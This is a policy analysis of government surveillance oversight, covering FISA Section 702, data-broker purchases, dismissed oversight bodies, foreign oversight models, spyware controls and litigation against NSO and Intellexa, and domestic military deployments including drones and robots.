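Defenders of the Section 702 surveillance programme say it is valuable and already well supervised. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the government says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the programme and that it helped stop a 2024 attack on a Taylor Swift concert. Officials argue that waiting for a judge would slow urgent investigations. They also argue that the law doesn't require a warrant to read data the government already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares reading this data to the FBI looking at a suspect's tax returns, and notes that the surveillance court has held four times that searching the data is not a separate search under the Constitution.

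Other courts have been less sure. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that such a search is a separate event for constitutional purposes, and a judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated a US resident's rights by searching for his messages without a warrant. Critics also point to the FBI's record. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* cites a court opinion that reported more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign. It argues that a warrant application helps even when a judge grants it, because someone has to swear to the facts and can be caught lying.

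The recent compliance figures are much better. The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of searches followed the rules in the year to April 2025, close to the government's own figure of 98.9%. At the government's rate, about 80 of the FBI's 7,413 recorded searches in 2025 would have broken the rules. But searches through the filter were missing from the records, so the percentage does not include them. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that most of the filtered searches would probably have been compliant, because they narrowed results that agents had obtained lawfully, but he accepted that nobody has the data to show this. The inspector general could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past", and found that its audit office was short of staff.

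The compliance rate is evidence that the 2024 reforms changed how agents behave, but it does not settle whether searches should require a warrant, because an FBI search can follow every rule without a judge's approval. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House that year on a tie vote, 212 to 212. A warrant requirement would protect only Americans and people in the United States, not foreigners abroad whose messages the NSA collects.

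### The data-broker loophole

Agencies can also buy information they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. Phone apps and advertising companies collect people's locations, contacts and browsing habits, and data brokers sell this data. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not cover data on open sale, since nobody is forced to hand it over.

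In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data from brokers, but the Senate never voted on it. Reformers now want to attach a similar ban to any renewal of Section 702. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, objects that data brokers have "nothing to do with this authority". Purchased data does not come from Section 702, but if agents had to get a warrant to search intercepted messages, they would have more reason to buy data about the same person instead.

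AI could matter most in the loophole that lets agencies buy phone location data without a surveillance court's approval. The movements of a million phones were once too much for a small team to study closely, but software can now pick out who attended a protest, where each person sleeps and whom they meet. Nextgov reports that concern about such tools has already influenced the debate in Congress.

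### Overseers the president can dismiss

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board needs three members to conduct official business. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left one Republican. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, arguing that a board whose job is to check the executive would be useless if the president could dismiss anyone who criticised him. A federal judge agreed in May 2025 and ordered their reinstatement, but an appeals court suspended the order that summer.

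The statute that created the board does not say that members can be dismissed only for cause, meaning for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Officials at many other agencies have that protection. It was the issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned Trump's removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court ruled for the president on June 29, 2026.

The argument for this result is that voters elect a president to run the executive branch and can punish a bad one at the next election, but they cannot hold anyone responsible for what executive officials do if those officials do not answer to the president. The Court's conservative majority made this argument in 2020, when it struck down limits on dismissing the head of a consumer finance agency. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention dismissing such officials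 and lets Congress decide how independent an agency should be. When the Court allowed Slaughter's removal to stand temporarily in September 2025, Kagan objected that it was transferring power from Congress to the president.

The accountability argument is more persuasive for a regulator than for a watchdog. The Federal Trade Commission makes rules and sues companies, so voters have a reason to want some control over it. The privacy board can't give orders and mostly tells Congress and the public what other officials are doing, which voters need to know to hold a president accountable. But after *Slaughter* it is hard to see how the dismissed members could win, because they lack even the statutory protection from removal that Slaughter had.

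The Supreme Court had treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently from other agencies in earlier orders. In May 2025 it called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", and that October it left Fed governor Lisa Cook in office while it considered, in *Trump v. Cook*, Trump's attempt to remove her. Intelligence overseers have no comparable history to rely on.

The privacy board's staff have continued to work, and in April 2026 they produced a report on Section 702. CyberScoop cites it as evidence that searches for Americans had fallen. Banner and Backbone relates that the report also found that the government had sent Congress four half-yearly compliance reports without declassifying any of them. A staff report can still inform Congress, but it does not have the standing of findings by Senate-confirmed members of both parties.

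The damage also affects Europe, because the European Commission relied partly on the board's supervision when it decided in 2023 that companies could send personal data to the United States. An EU court upheld that decision in September 2025 but judged the American safeguards as they stood in 2023.

President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate them, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice rule may still lead a future president to explain a dismissal, but only if that president obeys it.

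The president cannot dismiss the judges of the surveillance court or members of Congress. This makes it more important that the agencies report to them accurately, since fewer independent officials are left to check those reports.

### Overseers in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Other democracies divide oversight differently. The main distinction is between bodies that must approve surveillance before it starts and bodies that review it afterwards.

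| Body | When it acts | Effect of its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| UK judicial commissioners | Before most intrusive warrants take effect, with inspections afterwards | Binding on warrants |
| Dutch TIB | Before the services use special powers such as hacking | Binding |
| Dutch CTIVD | During and after operations | Mostly advisory, but binding on complaints and on some cyber operations |
| Canada's Intelligence Commissioner | Before certain ministerial authorisations take effect | Binding |
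| Canada's NSIRA | Afterwards | Advisory |

Britain's judicial commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges, check whether the warrants that ministers approve are necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, a warrant can take effect with only the minister's approval, but a commissioner must review it within three working days and can stop it. In 2024 Parliament loosened the system for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The agencies wanted this data partly to train AI. A commissioner can now approve a category of such data, and the agency can then add individual datasets in that category without asking a commissioner again.

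Britain's system for approving warrants has also failed to catch problems in how data is handled later. In 2023 a tribunal found that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully held people's data for years because it did not follow the rules on storing and deleting it. MI5 knew of serious problems but did not report them promptly, and ministers kept approving its warrants. A judge who approves a warrant has to assume that the agency will do what it promises, so inspections are also needed afterwards.

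The Netherlands has separate bodies for approving intelligence operations and reviewing them. The TIB has three members, at least two of them former judges, and an operation cannot go ahead if the TIB rejects the minister's permission for it. The CTIVD inspects the services' work and handles complaints. In 2022 it upheld a complaint by the campaign group Bits of Freedom and ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets, which held information on millions of people, most of whom were of no interest to the services. In 2024 a temporary law moved some checks on cyber operations from the TIB to the CTIVD, after the services complained that advance approval was too slow against hackers who keep changing servers. One TIB member, Bert Hubert, had resigned over the plan. The CTIVD can now order such an operation to stop once it is under way, but the government can appeal to the country's highest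 administrative court.

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews the national security work of every federal department, whereas most countries' reviewers are tied to particular agencies. It can see almost any document except cabinet secrets. Its recommendations are not binding, but it can investigate problems that a court cannot. In 2020 a Canadian federal judge found that the domestic intelligence service had failed to tell the court that some of the information behind its warrant applications probably came from illegal activity. The judge called for an outside review, which NSIRA carried out. It traced the failure to how the service and its government lawyers worked together.

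Refusal rates are a poor way to compare oversight bodies. A body may refuse few applications because it is weak, or because agencies have learned not to send it bad ones. The surveillance court in Washington turned down one of the three sets of certifications it ruled on in 2025, which is a high rate, but the agencies got approval seven weeks later after changing only some wording.

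## Controls on spyware and legal protection for journalists

An agency that can't get someone's messages from a phone company or a data broker may be able to break into the phone with spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone or computer to read its contents or listen through it. Encryption does not stop spyware, because the messages are readable on the device. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that about 100 countries have spyware or similar hacking tools, according to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). Most buy them from private companies. Journalists are frequent targets, and an agency that hacks a journalist also learns who their confidential sources are.

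### From the vendor to the phone

A company that wants to sell spyware to another country's interior ministry may need an export licence from its own government. A foreign government can blacklist the company, which cuts it off from technology it needs. The buyer's rules may forbid the purchase. Once the ministry has the spyware, it may need a judge's approval for each target. If targets find out, they can sue, and prosecutors can charge whoever broke the law.

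Predator, the spyware at the centre of a long scandal in Greece, got past nearly all of these barriers. Its seller, Intellexa, was based in Athens. The Greek government admitted in 2022 that it had licensed exports of Predator to Madagascar, and a sale inside Greece needed no export licence. The United States did not blacklist Intellexa until 2023. The Greek government denies that any state body used Predator, and no judge is known to have approved its use. That left only lawsuits and prosecutions, which began after the hacking had ended.

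### Export controls and blacklists

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge out of a country. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of arms and sensitive technology to control. In 2013 they added systems that create, deliver or command "intrusion software", along with equipment for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic. Security researchers complained that the wording also covered tools they use to find and report flaws, so in 2017 the members exempted that work.

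Wassenaar is not a treaty, and each member writes the lists into its own law and decides whom to license. Every member must consent to new entries, and Russia has blocked many proposals since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Israel, home to several leading spyware companies, is not a member but applies the lists in its own law.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation is binding and includes a catch-all for surveillance technology that is not on any control list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn that the product may be intended for internal repression or serious human-rights violations. An exporter who discovers such a risk must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. The catch-all covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, face recognition software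 that analyses stored video can qualify but does not do so automatically. National authorities issue the licences, so how strictly the rule is applied depends on each government. Companies can generally move these products between EU countries without a licence.

The US Entity List restricts exports to individually named organisations. Sending them American goods, software or technology requires a licence from the Commerce Department, which usually refuses. The department listed NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, in November 2021. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Supreme Court Allows WhatsApp to Sue NSO Group* notes that this limited the company's access to American technology. The department has also listed AI companies. In 2019 it added SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, Chinese makers of face recognition or camera systems, over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

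Outsiders can ask the Commerce Department to add a company to its Entity List, but they cannot force it to. Masnick and Cushing report in *entity list* that members of Congress asked the department in September 2026 to add Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire company. Listed companies also lobby to be removed. NSO, which is on the list, has made a close ally of President Trump its chairman, and it said in 2025 that American investors had bought it. The listing does not prevent such a purchase.

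The Treasury can impose tougher penalties through sanctions, which freeze a person's American assets and bar Americans from doing business with them. In 2024 it sanctioned several people behind the Predator spyware, but under Trump it has lifted the sanctions on three of them. One was Sara Hamou, an Intellexa manager whom an Athens court convicted about two months after the Treasury lifted her sanctions.

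Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get states and companies to agree on responsible use of commercial hacking tools. More than 20 states endorsed its code of practice for governments in 2025, including Greece, Italy and Poland, which have all had spyware scandals. The endorsing states promised, among other things, to control exports, oversee their own agencies' use of these tools and support victims. The code has no enforcement body, so a state that ignores it risks only embarrassment.

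| Instrument | Is it binding? | Does it cover face recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Only through members' own laws | Not on the list |
| EU dual-use regulation | Yes, for exporters in the EU | Sometimes, if designed for covert surveillance |
| US Entity List | Yes, for anyone supplying US technology | Yes, if the department lists the maker |
| Pall Mall code | No | No, it concerns hacking tools |

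### The American purchasing ban

A government can also restrict which spyware its own agencies use. President Biden's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States, or a significant risk that foreign governments will misuse it. One warning sign is that a foreign government has used the vendor's products to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents. An agency must also consider whether the vendor has responded to such misuse, for example by cancelling the customer's contract.

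Before an agency uses a product, a senior official must certify that it passes the test. The agency then notifies the president's national security adviser and normally waits seven days. The same group of officials can waive a ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. Reports under the order go to the White House, so Congress and the public may never see them.

The order has large gaps. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) points out that it does not cover spyware the government makes itself, or purchases by state and local police. Its test for misuse also covers only misuse by foreigners, so an American agency that used an approved product against American journalists would not necessarily breach the order, though it might break other laws.

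In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company that makes a spyware tool called Graphite. The Biden administration stopped work on the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration restarted it in August 2025, after an American private equity firm had bought Paragon. Procurement records show that ICE closed the contract on January 20, 2026.

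In a letter to Congress that April, however, ICE (2026) disclosed that its acting director, Todd Lyons, had approved a spyware tool for use against drug traffickers and terrorist groups that rely on encrypted messages. Lyons did not name the tool. He wrote that he had certified it under Biden's order, so the administration was still treating the order as in force.

The certification looks doubtful because the head of ICE is not one of the six officials who can certify a product under the order. The secretary of homeland security is, but only the attorney general may delegate the task. Unless the secretary also certified the tool, ICE did not follow the procedure. Outsiders can do little about this, because an executive order of this kind gives nobody a right to sue.

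The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told NPR in May that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner, but would not say whether ICE could still get Paragon's tools through a third party, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). In July Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC), demanded the contract, the legal authority for any use and the number of Americans targeted. His letter (HSGAC, 2026) says that staff had been asking since December 2025 without getting a substantive answer. Peters was then in the minority, which can ask for documents but usually cannot issue a subpoena.

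### The case for lawful use

Governments argue they need to hack phones because serious criminals now use encrypted apps, which ordinary wiretaps can't read. Lyons cited the deadliness of fentanyl and traffickers' use of encryption. NSO has long said it sells only to licensed police and intelligence agencies, to help them fight terrorism and serious crime.

Police hacking can work. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug gangs, and by June 2023 Europol had counted 6,558 resulting arrests worldwide. The police did not depend on a spyware company like NSO, and they collected users' messages in bulk, so the operation is better evidence for police hacking in general than for the commercial spyware trade.

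Police who can hack one suspect's phone with a judge's permission have less reason to demand that companies weaken encryption for everybody, a demand the European Court of Human Rights rejected in *Podchasov*. But spyware works just as well on a reporter's phone as on a trafficker's. It also depends on flaws in ordinary phones, which stay open to criminals for as long as the spyware vendor keeps them secret.

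### Legal protection for journalists in Europe and America

Laws that protect journalists' sources are mostly designed for cases where the authorities ask for the information. Typically, a court orders a reporter to name a source, the reporter refuses, and a judge decides. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* in 1996 that such an order needs "an overriding requirement in the public interest". In 2010 the court added that a judge or other independent body must review the demand before police see the material. Spyware gets around this protection because it lets the authorities take the information without asking, so the journalist has no chance to refuse.

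Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation that has mostly applied since August 2025, deals with spyware directly. States may not force journalists to reveal sources, or search or monitor them to find out. They may not put spyware on the devices of journalists, editorial staff or people close to them who might know the sources. But there are exceptions. Spyware needs a basis in law, an overriding public interest in the particular case and approval from a judge or another independent authority, which in an emergency can come afterwards. The person must be under investigation for one of two kinds of crime:

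- an offence on the list used for European arrest warrants, with a maximum sentence of at least three years;
- another serious offence with a maximum of at least five years.

Police must also show that no milder measure would be enough, and a court must review the surveillance regularly. The arrest-warrant list includes fraud and computer crime as well as terrorism and murder. A government that wanted to pursue a reporter over leaked files might therefore find a charge that fits, and the judge would then be the reporter's main protection.

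National security was the most disputed point in the negotiations over the European Media Freedom Act. Several governments wanted an explicit exemption for it. The final text has none, but it says the Act respects member states' responsibilities under the EU treaties, and governments may argue that this leaves intelligence agencies outside Article 4. Hungary challenged the Act in the EU's Court of Justice in 2024.

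An EU regulation binds national authorities even if parliament has not changed national law, so a journalist can rely on Article 4 in any national court. When the regulation took effect, press-freedom groups complained that many governments had not changed their surveillance laws to comply. The European Commission can take those governments to court, but such cases usually take years.

The United States has no federal law that protects journalists' sources. The House passed a bill to protect them without opposition in January 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. Journalists relied on a Justice Department policy that restricted demands for their records until Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew it in April 2025. In January 2026, the FBI searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson as part of a leak investigation.

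None of these protections helps people who do not know they have been hacked. A government can easily remove the duty to tell them, as happened in Greece. In 2020, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis asked the country's communications privacy authority whether anyone was monitoring him. The intelligence service had been tapping his phone. In March 2021, before he got an answer, parliament barred the authority from telling people about national security surveillance. Greece's highest administrative court found the ban unconstitutional in 2024. By then parliament had replaced it with a rule that lets targets learn of surveillance three years after it ends, if a committee agrees.

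Most spyware victims learn of the attack from technology companies or from researchers such as the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. Apple and WhatsApp warn users they believe are spyware targets. The companies have no general legal duty to do this, so victims depend on the companies' willingness to warn them and ability to detect the attack.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

WhatsApp sued the spyware maker NSO Group in California in 2019 for using the messaging service to infect about 1,400 phones in 20 countries. NSO claimed immunity as an agent of foreign governments, but the US Supreme Court let the case proceed in January 2023. The company also argued that its customers choose the targets. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken the main US anti-hacking law, because its software sent messages through WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus. Engadget's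 *Judge finds spyware-maker NSO Group liable for attacks on WhatsApp users* reports that she also penalised NSO for repeatedly failing to hand over evidence, including the source code.

In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167.3 million in punitive damages. Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million in October, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The reduced amount was nine times the compensation and brought the total to $4,447,190, the figure given in Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025).

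The injunction Hamilton issued at the same time permanently forbids NSO to target WhatsApp's users. It could harm NSO far more than the damages. NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", as quoted in BHRRC's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. NSO is challenging the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, and was still filing arguments in August 2026, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

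An injunction is useful only if somebody can prove a breach. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that the company had created test accounts and tried to trick users into clicking malicious links. A Meta investigator had found 23 accounts that he linked to NSO, but WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them because that would help spyware companies hide. Hamilton rejected the request in October for lack of "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern. Courts could reduce the problem by letting an independent expert examine such evidence in confidence.

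The injunction also protects only one service. According to WhatsApp's *Fighting Spyware* (2026), NSO's chief executive confirmed in court that NSO looks for other ways into phones, such as browsers and operating systems.

Individual victims have had less success in court than WhatsApp. Journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in the same federal court after Pegasus attacks on their phones. The court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the lower court dismissed it again in September 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The journalists plan to appeal. WhatsApp had advantages they lacked, including evidence from its own servers and the money for a seven-year case.

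### The inquiries in Italy, Poland and Greece

Italy's scandal began in January 2025, when WhatsApp warned about 90 users in several countries that someone had targeted them with Paragon's Graphite spyware. They included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and activists who rescue migrants at sea. That June, the Italian parliament's intelligence committee reported that the secret services had lawfully monitored two of the activists, but it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had ended its Italian contracts because the authorities declined its help in checking whether anyone had used Graphite on a journalist. NPR reports that the Citizen Lab and Italian prosecutors have since confirmed that journalists were among the targets. A vendor may therefore be able to cut off a customer faster than any court, but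 it decides when to do so and what evidence to share.

Poland's anti-corruption bureau bought Pegasus spyware in 2017 with 25 million zlotys from a justice ministry fund meant partly for crime victims. After the governing party lost the 2023 election, the new prosecutor general reported that the state had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. They included Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the opposition's 2019 parliamentary election campaign. Judges had approved such surveillance, but the agencies had not told them how powerful the tool was. Soon after the prosecutor general's report, the European Court of Human Rights condemned Poland's wider surveillance rules in *Pietrzak*.

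The Polish parliament set up a committee of inquiry in 2024. The Constitutional Tribunal, whose legitimacy the new government disputes, declared the committee unlawful, and several witnesses cited the ruling as a reason not to appear. Police had to bring in the former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, to testify in September 2025. Prosecutors then sought to charge him over the misuse of the justice fund, including the Pegasus money, and parliament lifted his immunity. Ziobro denies wrongdoing. Hungary gave him asylum in January 2026.

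Greece has convicted spyware sellers but no officials. After the spyware affair became public in 2022, the head of the intelligence service and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, along with Hamou and two businessmen, of illegally accessing phones and private communications. To Vima reports that the court counted 87 victims and sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months. They would serve only eight years because the offences were misdemeanours, and they remain free while they appeal. A Citizen Lab researcher said this was the first time a court had sentenced a spyware executive to prison, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026). Dilian says the verdict contradicts the evidence.

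The judge had to drop the charges relating to 108 other people because they had not filed complaints, which Greek law requires for some privacy offences. This rule makes little sense for secret surveillance.

Nobody has established who ordered the hacking. Supreme Court prosecutors cleared state agencies in 2024, despite what Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) calls documented evidence of official involvement. The trial judge sent the file back to them to look for accomplices and possible espionage. In April 2026 the chief prosecutor refused to reopen the case, saying the trial had produced no new evidence. The judge had also asked whether anyone had illegally traded in spyware after December 2022. According to To Vima, the prosecutor answered that the testimony on this point concerned a system for analysing large amounts of data, not spyware. By that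 reasoning, a ban on spyware would not cover AI tools that analyse what spyware collects.

A new chief prosecutor refused again in August. Dilian has claimed publicly that Intellexa sold only to state bodies, which makes him an obvious witness. Dnews' *Latest Predator Ruling Renews Questions About Greece's Judicial Independence* reports that the prosecutor declined to question him as one because Dilian might be criminally liable. Prime Minister Mitsotakis took direct control of the intelligence service in 2019. Dnews' *Mitsotakis Sidesteps Predator Spyware Question* reports that at a news conference in September 2026 he would not rule out that a state body had bought Predator, and said the courts had already dealt with the matter.

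Eight of the victims sued Intellexa and people linked to it in July for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026) reports that Koukakis has taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights for failing to investigate properly. The four convicted defendants' appeal is due to begin on December 11.

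## Soldiers, police and armed robots at home

A government can use surveillance to identify its opponents, but it needs force to arrest them or clear a street. Most democracies use police for this and keep soldiers for foreign enemies. Police answer to civilian law and need grounds for each arrest. In the United States, states and cities run most policing, while federal agencies such as the FBI and ICE enforce federal law. The president commands the regular military. Governors normally command the National Guard, a mostly part-time force that helps with disasters and unrest.

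### The American statutes

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to "willfully" use "any part of" the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Only federal prosecutors, who answer to the president, can bring charges, and they hardly ever have. In practice, states enforce the Act by suing. Courts generally read it to bar soldiers from making arrests, conducting searches or controlling crowds, but to allow indirect help such as lending equipment.

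The Insurrection Act is the main exception. A president may send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. He may also send them without a request if unlawful obstructions or a rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He may do the same if violence or a conspiracy obstructs federal law or deprives people of rights that their state fails to protect. He must first order the crowd to disperse, but he does not need Congress's approval, and the Act sets no time limit on the deployment. Invoking the Act does not impose martial law, under which the military takes over from civilian government.

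The National Guard can serve under a governor at the state's expense, under a governor at federal expense, or under the president, who "federalises" it. The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply while a governor is in command. A president with a willing governor can therefore put Guard troops on city streets without federalising them, as happened in Memphis and New Orleans in 2025.

### Trump v. Illinois

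On October 4, 2025, President Trump federalised 300 members of the Illinois Guard against the governor's will, to protect federal staff and buildings around Chicago, where protesters had confronted immigration officers. Texas Guard troops followed. Trump relied on a 1908 statute that lets a president federalise the Guard if there is an invasion or rebellion, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United ...". He had first used it in Los Angeles that June. JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025) notes that no president had previously used it over a governor's objection.

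A federal judge blocked the Chicago deployment, and on December 23 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 not to lift the ban. The case depended on the meaning of "regular forces". Both sides had assumed the phrase meant civilian officers such as ICE agents. The trial judge thought it meant the regular army, and a law professor, Marty Lederman, sent the justices historical evidence that she was right. According to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*, state militias had a reputation for poor discipline in 1908, so it made sense to try the army first.

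In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), five Supreme Court justices accepted that reading. They reasoned that if the Guard statute requires the president to be unable to execute the laws with the army, it probably applies only where the army could lawfully execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids the army to do so, so the president needs an exception. Trump cited no statute, only an inherent power to protect federal personnel and property. But the government has long argued that such protection doesn't violate the Posse Comitatus Act because it is not "executing the laws". The majority replied that, if so, it is not executing the laws under the Guard statute either.

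Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone too far. He would have ruled only that Trump had not yet found the army unable to do the job. He gave the example of a mob about to storm a courthouse in Philadelphia, with the army too far away to help. Under the majority's reasoning, the president presumably could not federalise the nearby Guard under this statute. Kavanaugh also warned that presidents might now use regular soldiers more often.

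Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, objected that Illinois had won on an argument it gave up in the lower courts. He also said the majority had added words to the statute. He argued that a president whom the law forbids to use the army is "unable" to use it, just as a driver with a suspended licence is "unable" to drive to work. That is a fair reading of the word, but it would make the condition almost meaningless, because the Posse Comitatus Act nearly always bars a president from using the army to enforce the law. Alito's stronger point is that the ruling oddly allows federalised Guard troops to arrest immigrants but not to guard a federal building. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately, asking when, if ever, the Constitution allows professional soldiers to police the country.

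The ruling left a president at least two ways to send troops. The law professor Jack Goldsmith points out in *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois* (2025) that a president could send regular troops under the claimed power to protect federal property, or invoke the Insurrection Act, whose triggers are vaguer. Just Security identifies obstacles to both. The government had told the Court that regular soldiers were so ill-suited to the Chicago mission that using them could "significantly impede" immigration enforcement. It had also insisted that the troops were not executing any laws, which would make it awkward to invoke an act about executing them. The second obstacle looks like a weak safeguard to me, since an administration could simply order the troops to enforce the law.

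The Court also left open whether judges may review a president's finding that an emergency exists. Alito cited an 1827 precedent under which the president alone decides whether one exists.

### Los Angeles and Washington since the ruling

Trump withdrew the federalised troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but promised to return "perhaps in a much different and stronger form". In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2 to 1 that he had unlawfully federalised 4,000 National Guard members in Los Angeles. The same three judges had let that deployment go ahead in June 2025, when they gave the president a "great level of deference", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). This time the court held that a rebellion means a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against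 the government as a whole. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomes this narrow definition and the court's position that a president's claims get only limited deference.

Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the dissenting judge thought the court should not have ruled because the administration wanted to drop its appeal. California's attorney general called dropping the appeal an attempt to keep the option of calling up the troops again. The judgment may deter a future deployment, but it came 16 months after the troops arrived and about ten months after they got orders to leave.

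Washington, D.C. is not a state and has no governor, so the president commands its National Guard directly. Trump sent troops there in August 2025 to fight crime. A judge ruled the deployment illegal that November, but an appeals court let it continue during the appeal and heard the case on October 14, 2026. The force peaked at about 5,000 in the summer and had fallen to about 2,900 by October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). The Pentagon has extended the mission to January 2029. In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved 60 more vehicles for it, including marked police cars and Humvees, according to Parks's *Hegseth expands National Guard patrols in DC with military vehicles and boats* (2026).

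Many of the troops in Washington come from other states and remain under their governors' command. *Newly elected Democratic governors could bring troops home* (Dempsey and Jaime, 2026) counts 662 from six states that elected Democratic governors in November. Once in office, those governors can recall their troops, though the administration could look for replacements.

### Germany's constitutional limit

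Germany's armed forces may act inside the country only where the constitution expressly permits it, mainly to help after disasters and to help police fight organised and militarily armed insurgents. They may be used against insurgents only if the existence or democratic order of the country or one of its states is under threat and the police cannot cope. Either chamber of parliament can order the troops to stop. The Insurrection Act gives the US Congress no such power, so Congress would have to pass a new law, probably over the president's veto. The German rule is also harder to remove than an ordinary law, because amending the constitution requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

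### Whether the statutes cover machines

The Posse Comitatus Act generally makes it a crime to "willfully" use "any part of" the armed services to enforce the law. That wording covers Army drones as well as soldiers. But if a commander sends an autonomous drone to watch a march and it blocks the marchers' path on its own, prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone willfully used it for policing.

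Some related rules are harder to apply to machines. A 1981 law lets the military share equipment and information with police, but requires the Pentagon to prevent "direct participation by a member" of the services in searches and arrests. A robot is not a member, but a soldier who steers one remotely probably still participates. It is less clear whether the restriction applies if police borrow the robot or if it acts without an operator.

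The limits depend heavily on who runs the machine:

| Operator | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? | Other main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Regular military | Yes | Pentagon policy |
| Federalised Guard | Probably, though Alito doubts it | Pentagon policy |
| Guard under a governor | No | State law and the governor's orders |
| Military contractor | Unclear | The contract and ordinary criminal law |
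| Federal civilian agency | No | The Constitution and agency policy |
| State or local police | No | The Constitution, state law and city rules |

The Act does not cover federal civilian agencies, which leaves a large gap. During the Los Angeles protests in June 2025, Customs and Border Protection flew Predator drones over the city. The Air Force has used the same family of aircraft in war, but the Act did not apply because the border agency is civilian.

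The Constitution limits the force any government officer may use, but courts developed the test with human officers in mind. They ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, and allow deadly force when a suspect seriously threatens the officer or others. An operator who steers a robot from a safe distance is in no danger, so self-defense should not justify a killing, though a threat to bystanders still could.

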